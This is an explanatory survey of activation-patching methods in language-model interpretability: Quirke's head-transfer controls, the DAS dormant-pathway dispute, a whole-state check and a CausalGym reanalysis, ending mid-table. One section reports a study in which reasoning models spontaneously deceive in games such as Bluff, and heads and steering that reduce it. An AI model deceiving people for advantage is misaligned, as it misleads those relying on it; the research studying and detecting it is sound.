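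Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 25 short questions from each of five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as being odd or even), dates and clock times. A sixth family, about facts such as capital cities, served only as a comparison.

### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four findings that researchers often run together:

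- Necessity: removing the head harms one task more than others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read the requested computation from the head's output.
- Repair: after an ablation, putting the head's original output back into the same prompt restores performance.
- Transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the source prompt's computation.

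To measure necessity, Quirke zeroed a head at every token, recorded how far the right answer's log-probability fell, and subtracted the largest fall in any other family. Quirke used this score to select five heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and family. The effect of zeroing all five was clearly specific to their own family in 13 combinations, included considerable damage to other families in two, and was not specific in three. For instance, zeroing Mistral's five "arithmetic" heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on another family.

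To test decodability, a classifier stored the average activation for each label and assigned each new activation to the label with the nearest average. Using the combined output of five chosen heads, it identified a question's family 76–93% of the time. But random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better, so this result does not distinguish the chosen heads from random ones.

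Repair is a fraction:

repair = (damage from zeroing − damage left after restoring) / damage from zeroing

Restoring a head's output at every token would undo the ablation, so any head would score 1. Quirke therefore restored it at only some tokens. If restoring it at the prompt's tokens repairs most of the damage, the head's output matters while the model processes the question. If restoring it at the answer positions repairs most of the damage, the output matters while the model produces the answer. This shows when the head contributes, but not what information its output carries. The toy component described earlier, whose output only had to stay at 3 or above, could pass the tests of necessity and repair without carrying any information about the answer.

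### Clock arithmetic in Qwen

On questions that ask for the time a given number of hours before or after another time, zeroing Qwen's five chosen heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, leaving about 15% of its original probability. The worst-affected family among the other questions lost 0.486 nats, leaving about 62%.

The leading head of the five is head 0 of layer 0. When Quirke zeroed only this head, restoring it over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. These results could suggest that the head registers whether the question asks for addition or subtraction, but they are not enough to establish it.

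Quirke then copied the head's state, at all prompt positions, from addition questions into subtraction questions. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as likely. The right answer's log-probability fell by about 0.28 nats, so the source prompt's answer gained 1.489 nats relative to it. This looks like a successful transfer of addition.

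But the source's answer also rose by 1.338 nats when the source and target prompts asked for the same computation, so a change of operation could not have caused that rise. These control patches also reduced the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 62.5% to 50%. Patching all five heads raised the source's answer by 1.328 nats when the prompts asked for different computations and by 1.600 nats when they asked for the same one.

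The patch made the source's answer more likely, but also impossible times and answers in the wrong format. Quirke concludes that the patch brings over general features of the source prompt. This is unsurprising for a head in the first layer, whose input is only the individual tokens. Copying its output at every prompt position may be much like partly replacing the question's text.

### What each control rules out

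Suppose the target prompt asks for the time 2 hours before 5:00, so the right answer is 3:00. These invented source prompts show how the controls differ:

| Patch | Source prompt | Expected result if the state carries only the operation | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test | 2 hours after 5:00 (7:00) | 7:00 becomes more likely | – |
| Same computation | 1 hour before 9:00 (8:00) | 8:00 does not become more likely | The patch brings over general features of the source prompt |
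| Same answer | 2 hours after 1:00 (3:00) | 3:00 becomes less likely | The patch brings over the answer |
| Same prompt | 2 hours before 5:00 (3:00) | Nothing changes | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |

The same-computation control matches the real test imperfectly. In the real test, the source and target prompts share a template and candidate answers, whereas a control prompt with different numbers carries over more content that is absent from the target. The control's larger effect shows that content unrelated to a change of operation can produce an effect of at least 1.209 nats, but the operation may still contribute to the 1.209 nats measured in the real test.

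The same-answer control is needed because the real test can't distinguish a head that carries the answer "7:00" from one that carries the operation "add". Both prompts in the real test use the same numbers, so 7:00 is both the source prompt's answer and the result of adding in the target prompt. In the same-answer control, a head that carries the answer would change the score of 3:00 in the opposite direction from one that carries the operation.

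Accuracy is less informative there, because a real switch to addition would also make the model answer wrongly. In Mistral's comparison questions, patching the five chosen heads lowered the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%, and the same-answer control lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%. Quirke counts this as evidence of a broad effect, but a transferred operation would also lower accuracy in the control, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

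The same-prompt control tests whether the patching procedure itself disrupts the model. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used a similar check when moving states from one language model into another. Putting the receiving model's own states back through the same code left its accuracy unchanged at 8.84%, whereas random vectors of the usual size reduced it to zero. Passing this check shows that the procedure doesn't itself reduce accuracy, but not that it could detect a transferable state.

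Whether a source prompt with the same computation is a suitable decoy depends on what the target prompt lacks. In Quirke's control, the target is already a subtraction prompt, so another subtraction prompt supplies no new operation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) instead tests whether a patch can rescue a model's use of a rule. One of its controls takes head states from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. Any remaining rescue must come from something independent of the tokens, such as the rule itself. But the researchers also require the original source to beat this control, so a head that carried only the abstract rule would fail because it would work equally well from either source.

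### The other heads

Quirke's main comparison contains eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring prompt positions repaired at least 0.7 of the damage. None passed the transfer test. Besides the Qwen clock head, they were:

| Model and family | Head or set | Repair from prompt positions | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digit properties | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
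| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five chosen heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | Five chosen heads | 0.83 | +0.088 |

Five of the seven changes are close to zero or negative. The two positive ones are in Mistral's comparison questions, where a control again moved the scores by a similar amount. For the single head, the source's answer gained 0.236 nats relative to the right answer in the real test and 0.279 in the control, where both prompts asked for the same comparison.

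The Llama comparison heads are the best evidence for Quirke's conclusion. Repair from prompt positions was almost complete for these heads. The source and target prompts had the same candidate numbers but opposite relations, such as the largest and the smallest, and copying the heads' states from source to target changed none of the model's top answers. The same-prompt control had almost no effect, so a fault in the procedure doesn't explain the result.

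Some of the Mistral failures are less surprising, because a head is a poor candidate for transferring a comparison if its output doesn't show which comparison the prompt requests. The classifier identified a question's family 91% of the time from the combined output of Mistral's five comparison heads, but it identified the particular comparison only 4% of the time from head 1 of layer 8 alone. For the dates head, the figure was 56%, not much better than choosing at random between "before" and "after". Quirke marks both heads as decodable, although the classifier couldn't reliably identify the comparison from either.

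Head 12 of layer 23, one of Qwen's five arithmetic heads, behaved differently. Restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of it. Copying the five heads' states over the last four tokens raised the source prompt's answer by 0.460 nats and reduced how often the right answer ranked first from 96.9% to 88.1%. Copying only the other four heads' states did not change how often the right answer ranked first. Quirke interprets head 12 as supporting the answer while the model produces it, not as selecting the operation.

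Even the head's specificity to arithmetic depended on the measure. Zeroing the head harmed arithmetic more than any other family when the harm was measured in log-probability. But when Quirke let the model write its answers, the same ablation spoiled 9.2% of 120 arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of answers in another family.

### Could the test detect a transferable state?

The failed transfers could also mean that the test is insensitive, so Quirke looked for positive controls in which a transferable state is known to exist. One came from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which identified a small set of heads (ten in GPT-J) that seem to carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Combining these heads' average outputs gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream of another prompt can make the model perform the task there.

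In the positive control, adding a known function vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0%. These prompts did not specify the task, so the vector only had to supply missing information. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success with the same vector stayed at zero. Quirke's head tests were all of this harder kind, in which the patch must override an instruction. They also differed from the positive control by replacing head outputs instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

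Quirke trained a two-layer toy model to add and subtract modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of the result. Three versions with different random starting weights all learned the task perfectly. In one of them, the residual stream at the token naming the operation encoded the operation compactly, and swapping that state between prompts gave a transfer score of 0.97. Adding the average difference between addition and subtraction states raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%. The strongest control vector of the same length raised it to 33%.

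The other two versions solved the task without forming a strong state of this kind. The test had no known signal to recover in them, so Quirke treats them as inconclusive rather than as failures of the method. The evidence that the intervention can override an instruction therefore comes from one toy model. It doesn't show that patching a single head would reveal such a state in a 7-billion-parameter model.

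Quirke therefore does not conclude that transferable states are absent. Overriding an explicit instruction in the real models apparently depends on attention, and no positive control covers that case. The operation might also be in MLPs, in a direction in the residual stream, or spread across several heads. The full test with matched controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family.

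Moving more of the state can succeed. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) copied the entire residual stream between prompts that each contained a text and a question about it. If the source question is where a story takes place and the target question is what a character is called, a successful patch makes the model give the location of the target's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, this hybrid answer received at least 70% of the normalised probability. Copying the source prompt's answer can't explain the result, because that answer would be the location of a different story.

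*Where's the Plan?* also succeeded in moving whole states. In Qwen3-32B, its patch produced the new rhyme word in up to 90% of trials, while the upper confidence limit for its two decoys never exceeded 17%. These studies used other models and tasks, but they show that a patch can carry a request or a planned word into another prompt. If a transfer from one head fails, it may therefore be because that head carries too little of the relevant state.

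Quirke did try a residual-stream direction for two-step problems such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. The direction distinguished addition from subtraction well, but injecting it produced the source operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The upper limit p of the 95% confidence interval solves

(1 − p)³² = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.109. This is below the success rate of 0.30 that Quirke had specified in advance as the effect worth detecting. A second form, (a + b) + c, gave the same result. In the multiplication problems, however, the injection had a strong effect on the model in only one of the two directions. Neither form had a positive control at the layer where Quirke intervened.

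### Deception in written reasoning

Merrill and Srivastava (*The Point of No Return*, 2026) used a different set of decoys to test whether particular heads support a decision to deceive. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where misleading someone is advantageous, without telling the models to mislead anyone. In the card game Bluff, for example, a player puts cards face down and claims a rank, and the claim is a lie if the cards don't match it.

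To find where a model commits to deception, they cut its written reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended deceptively. They counted a sentence as a point of commitment if adding it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Such a sentence occurred in 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive examples and 58% of R1-Distill Qwen-7B's, with the other two models in between.

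The researchers paired each deceptive sentence at a point of commitment with an honest continuation of the same preceding text. They copied selected heads' states from the honest text into the run on the deceptive sentence, token by token, and measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence's tokens became. A reduction of 50% means the sentence's typical token became half as probable.

They ranked the heads on Bluff examples and took the smallest set, doubling the size each time, that reached a 50% reduction. They then tested these sets on new Bluff examples and in other situations. The sets ranged from 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3% of a model's total. Four decoys tested different explanations:

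- Random heads, equal in number to the selected ones, test whether disturbing any set of that size would do.
- Layer-matched heads, drawn as in Huang's study of GPT-2, test whether the selected heads merely come from sensitive layers.
- Shuffled deceptive sources use the selected heads but replace their states with averages from ten deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning. They test whether the replacement needs to be honest.
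- A shuffled deceptive direction leaves the selected heads' states in place and adds an average difference between deceptive and honest states. If the heads carry that difference, a push towards deception should not suppress a deceptive sentence.

The table gives the percentage reduction on new Bluff examples, followed by the average in other situations:

| Intervention | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
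|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, honest source | 57.6 / 52.8 | 53.2 / 48.2 | 45.5 / 30.7 | 75.4 / 77.3 |
| Random heads | 10.4 / 12.6 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 27.9 / 28.8 |
| Layer-matched heads | 12.4 / 12.8 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 25.2 / 31.4 |
| Shuffled deceptive sources | 32.5 / 18.7 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 67.1 / 69.1 |
| Shuffled deceptive direction | 6.3 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 6.6 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

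The selected heads clearly matter more for these sentences than random or layer-matched heads do, but it is much less clear how much of the effect comes from honesty. On Bluff, replacing the selected heads' states with unrelated deceptive ones reproduced 56 to 75% of the reduction in the first three models and 89% in GPT-OSS-20B, where about 8 percentage points remained.

Merrill and Srivastava explain that replacing a state with one from another context is itself disruptive, and that they score one exact sentence, which the model's original states favour. But the honest source also comes from a sentence with different words, so part of that source's effect must have the same cause.

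The remaining difference may not be due to honesty alone. The honest state comes from the same preceding text and a single continuation, while the decoy averages states from ten unrelated sentences. Averaging probably makes the decoy less disruptive, but the unrelated contexts probably make it more disruptive. A closer decoy would come from another deceptive sentence that the model generated from the same preceding text, because it would differ much less from the honest state in ways other than honesty.

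The deceptive-direction control had little effect in three models, as the researchers expected. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, outside Bluff, pushing the heads towards deception halved the probability of the deceptive sentence's typical token. This is hard to explain if those heads carry a simple honest-versus-deceptive signal, and it suggests that the model is sensitive to many changes in them.

The results outside Bluff show that the choice of heads generalises, but the patches do not transfer state in Quirke's sense, because each takes its honest state from the same preceding text as the deceptive sentence. A steering experiment came closer. It averaged the difference between honest and deceptive states on Bluff and added this average to the same heads in all five situations. In Qwen-7B, the only model steered, adding this direction for the first 50 generated tokens reduced deception from 63.0%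 to 51.9% of continuations, averaged over ten starting points per situation. This is more direct evidence about deception than the patching results, because a model can avoid one deceptive sentence and still express the same lie in other words.

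## Patching a learned part of a state: the dormant-pathway dispute

Copying one head's state into another prompt may change too little to transfer a behaviour, yet copying a single direction of a state can change the output more than copying the entire state does. This happens in subspace patching, where a researcher replaces only part of a state, often just its extent along one direction. Let h be a state in the target prompt, s the matching state in the source prompt, and v̂ a direction of length 1. The patched state is

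h′ = h + (s·v̂ − h·v̂)v̂

The projection used in amnesic probing sets the component along v̂ to zero. Subspace patching instead sets that component to its value from the source prompt and leaves everything orthogonal to v̂ unchanged.

Researchers usually find the direction v̂ by training it to produce the same effect that they later report as evidence. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether such a direction shows how the network works or only what a well-chosen edit can make it do.

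### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

The best-known training method is distributed alignment search (DAS), designed for variables that a network spreads over several units (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*).

Their example is a network with two hidden units that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "yes" if the units add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1), which add up to 1.88. If a researcher tries to change the first input from 0 to 1 by copying only the first unit from the (1, 1) run, this gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "no". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate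 and rotates the result again, the units add up to 1.88 and the output becomes "yes".

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might follow and uses it to predict the answer after each patch. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted answers more likely. The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

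Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, written (w = x) = (y = z). DAS reached 100% accuracy for the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, whereas the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search reached 60%. These figures come from the pairs used for training.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which serve as a decoy because they can't have learned the task. In small networks, DAS could not raise accuracy above the 50% expected by chance. But accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. So with enough directions to search, DAS can find some that work even in a network that was never trained.

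### A three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a trained direction can produce the right answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only unit 3 passes the input to the output.

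Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Part patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixture is the direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state's component along v̂ is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the target run, so the patch adds (4/√2)v̂ = (2, 2, 0). The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two runs, and the dormant unit turns it into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone has no effect.

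The patch sets unit 2 to 2, a value no input produces, and so activates a dormant pathway. The resulting state, (3, 2, 1), is off-distribution in the way that Grant and colleagues classify as harmful rather than harmless. If v̂ makes an angle α with unit 1, the patch changes unit 2 by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where v̂ mixes the two units equally.

Patching either unit 3 or the mixture changes the output from 1 to 5, so a search based only on outputs has no basis for favoring the one that the network uses.

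### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. In sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model avoids the repeated name largely by using its position, first or second, in the opening clause. According to Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis, heads in layers 7 and 8 write that signal to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

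The researchers used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. The test sentences used new names, places and objects, and a new template. The main measure was

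decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

At 100%, the model no longer prefers either name on average. Above 100%, it prefers the wrong one.

| Part patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected component removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
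| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected component removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference.

The rows with a component removed show the researchers' diagnostic. A matrix converts the MLP's 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The researchers split the MLP direction into the component this matrix discards and the component it passes on, then patched along the second alone. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for the residual-stream direction they removed only the component that doesn't affect where three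 of the name-copying heads attend. If a direction carries the signal in the way the network uses it, the patch should work about as well after the removal as before. Most of the effect disappeared for the MLP direction but remained for the residual-stream direction.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a decoy control. They trained a direction on the neurons of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. Patching along this direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added that change to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding a direction that works in the layer-8 MLP isn't evidence that this MLP has learned anything about them.

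A random MLP can do this because it reads from and writes to the residual stream. The stream already contains the signal, so some combination of the MLP's neurons will vary with it. The MLP's output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one that later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

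They report a similar result for facts. They trained directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, that changed its factual answers, for example making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected component or patched the whole MLP. They also examined ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix and that often works in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on a single direction closely matched the ROME edit, and this intervention stopped working without its disconnected component. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

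### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the developers of DAS, responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the main measurements but reject the word "illusion". Their own runs gave similar accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

Their central argument is that a disconnected component is normal. Earlier layers determine the directions in which a state varies, later layers determine which directions affect the output, and training doesn't force the two to match. Even unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the input, has a large disconnected component. The output depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1). Unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along that line, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on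 the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When Wu and colleagues patch with only (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the diagnostic would reject unit 3 even though it is the right answer.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The remaining component has a length of about 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 because they patch along the line it defines. In this network, rescaling removes the problem, because the patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse.

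But the mixture of units 1 and 2 then passes the diagnostic too, since its remaining component lies along the same line. Without rescaling, the diagnostic preserves 20% of unit 3's effect and 40% of the mixture's, so the wrong direction scores higher. The toy network supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the diagnostic, though for a different reason from theirs. The diagnostic can be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs instead of one, so different directions can leave different remaining components.

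Wu and colleagues also argue that the mixture may be as legitimate a description of the network as unit 3. The same output can be written as x − x + x, where the mixture contributes x, the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and unit 3 contributes x. Patching the mixture changes only the first term. The algebra doesn't determine which of the two positive terms is the real copy of the input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network, but point out that rewriting a real model this way would mean combining an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

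The reply's remaining objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. In earlier work on another language model, they got DAS accuracies of around 85%. They add that even halving the logit difference can be a trivial change. If only two names are possible, the difference halves when the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

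Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four heads write the position signal, so no single component should be expected to change the answer. Three components, each with an effect as large as the MLP direction's, would be enough to change it.

In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than force one particular answer. This serious weakness doesn't affect the experiment on names, which used new sentences for testing.

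### What the two sides disagree about

Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts of a network produce its behaviour on ordinary inputs, so they count an effect against the direction if it appears only because the patch activated a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues want to know how the network responds to a defined set of interventions, so they learn something true about the network's structure from any direction that reliably changes the output. They would regard a well-established case of such a dormant-pathway effect as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

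Under one view, GPT-2's layer-8 MLP plays no real part in the task. Under the other, it contains two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely, because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly in every MLP along the route. The result with random weights also makes it hard to believe that the MLP learned these signals for the task. But the signals could still be a by-product of the network's geometry, and Wu and colleagues' argument only requires that they exist. Neither side can check its description directly, because nobody knows the true mechanism, as researchers would if they had planted the pathway themselves.

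### When a part has more effect than the whole

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed in *Whose Effect Is It?* comparing every learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same location. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect is what the network itself passes on through that location when the prompt changes. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state reproduces the source run's output exactly, so the effect equals T, the total effect of replacing the target prompt with the source prompt. At most other locations, the researcher has to measure the effect.

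Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole to first order, that is, when the output is treated as a linear function of the state. This approximation is accurate for small changes. If c is the change in the state and g holds the output's sensitivity to each coordinate, the output changes by g·c. Splitting c into perpendicular parts splits g·c into matching parts. The effect of one part therefore exceeds the effect of the whole exactly when the rest has a negative effect. For example, if one part has an effect of +3 and the whole has an effect of +1, the rest must have an effect of −2.

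These numbers can arise in a state with only two coordinates. Suppose replacing the target prompt with the source prompt changes the state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 4.9 for each unit of the second:

| Part copied | Change in state | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Along a slanted direction | (0.6, 0.49) | 0.6 + 2.4 = +3 |
| The rest | (0.4, −0.49) | 0.4 − 2.4 = −2 |
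| Whole state | (1, 0) | +1 |

The second coordinate is the same in both runs, but the slanted patch raises it. Copying the rest of the state as well would cancel that increase. The increase accounts for 2.4 of the +3 effect, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the slanted direction isolates the variable better.

If the output did not depend on the first coordinate at all, copying the whole state would have no effect, but the slanted patch would still change the output. The first coordinate would then be disconnected and the second dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues' mixture. The dormant pathway is therefore an extreme case of a more general effect.

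### How the training objective creates the excess

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so it favours directions with large effects, even effects larger than the whole state's. To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. These included cross-entropy and the squared difference between the patch's effect and T, which penalises effects that are too large as well as too small.

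They first did this at the last state before the output, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3%. Since only the objective had changed, this is strong evidence that most of the excess over T comes from the cross-entropy objective.

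Testing on new prompts does not necessarily reveal the problem, because a direction's exaggerated effect can generalise along with the direction. When the researchers trained on some templates of the two-name task and tested on others, cross-entropy training still produced an excess in all 13 cases.

Inside six smaller models, the researchers tested 18,221 locations, each a particular part of the sentence at a particular layer. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T, compared with 0.86 T for the DAS direction.

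Most of that difference came from attention. When the researchers fixed all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T. Across all locations, fixing attention removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Learned directions therefore often work by changing how much later tokens attend to the patched one.

Changing the objective helps less inside the network. Directions trained with a squared error toward T still had effects that exceeded those of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, only slightly less than the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. The excess largely disappeared only when the researchers used each location's whole-state effect as the target. A direction trained to match that effect should come close to it, so the match is not evidence that the direction carries the variable, but it does show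 that researchers can set the size of a learned effect by choosing the target.

An untrained direction gives more independent support. For tasks other than choosing between names, the researchers subtracted the average state for one class of prompt from the average for the other and patched along the difference. This procedure does not optimize for a large effect, and the results were close to those of whole-state patching.

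### CausalGym reanalysed

These findings affect CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2024. It ranks direction-finding methods by how strongly patching along the directions they find changes the output on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS ranked first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the token positions of the source and target prompts in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 published entries, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. With the error corrected, the scores for the linear probes and the difference between class averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks. DAS still scored above whole-state patching on all 19, at each of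 the five model sizes retested.

The researchers then rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models. At the locations where DAS scored best, its entire lead came from its excess over whole-state patching. The ranking therefore rewards optimizing for large effects, and the lead does not show that DAS finds the variable more precisely.

CausalGym's own decoy supports this interpretation. CausalGym retrains each method on a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts the score on that task from the score on the real task. On this measure, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

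Other published conclusions held up better. CausalGym traced how information about a word such as "no", which permits a later "any", moves through the sentence. In the rebuilt map for Pythia-1B, that path followed the locations where patching the whole state had the largest effects.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with a confidence interval. Where the network may need several parts of the sentence together, also measure what the location adds when another part in the same layer is patched, and use the larger effect.
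2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. If the multiple is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If the learned direction has a clear effect but whole-state patching does not, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each location and requires no training.

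The check classifies the two directions learned in GPT-2 differently. The MLP direction falls under the third step, because patching it cuts the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP gives −8%. The residual-stream direction falls under the second step, because patching it gives 140.7%, while patching the whole state gives 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence for the residual-stream direction. The heads thought to supply the position signal write to it, and it is similar to the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive (cosine 0.78). An effect larger than the whole state's therefore doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

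A smaller or equal effect also doesn't show that a direction corresponds to the variable. In the toy network, the mixture and the whole state both give an output of 5, so the mixture would pass. The check only tests whether an effect is too large to come from the network alone.

Whole-state patching also measures only a net effect. If the layer-8 MLP contained two signals that cancel, copying the whole MLP would have almost no effect, just as if neither signal existed. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether the MLP direction is an illusion or evidence of hidden structure.

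## Detecting right answers produced by the wrong mechanism

The dispute over GPT-2's MLP concerns one direction in one layer, but any intervention that takes a network off-distribution might activate a dormant pathway. In their November 2025 study, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods take networks off-distribution:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of state
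- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- patching along directions trained with a version of DAS

They measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into another. They used the distance between two sets of ordinary states as the baseline.

They also prove that their disc example is typical of patches that swap individual coordinates. If the ordinary states fill a convex region, at least one such patch lands outside it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

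### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A patch can move a state outside its ordinary range without affecting anything. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. They call it pernicious if it activates a dormant pathway or changes behaviour in situations the researcher didn't test.

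Their example of a pernicious divergence is small enough to check by hand. A state of four numbers feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two ordinary states of each class. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this to each B state:

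| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
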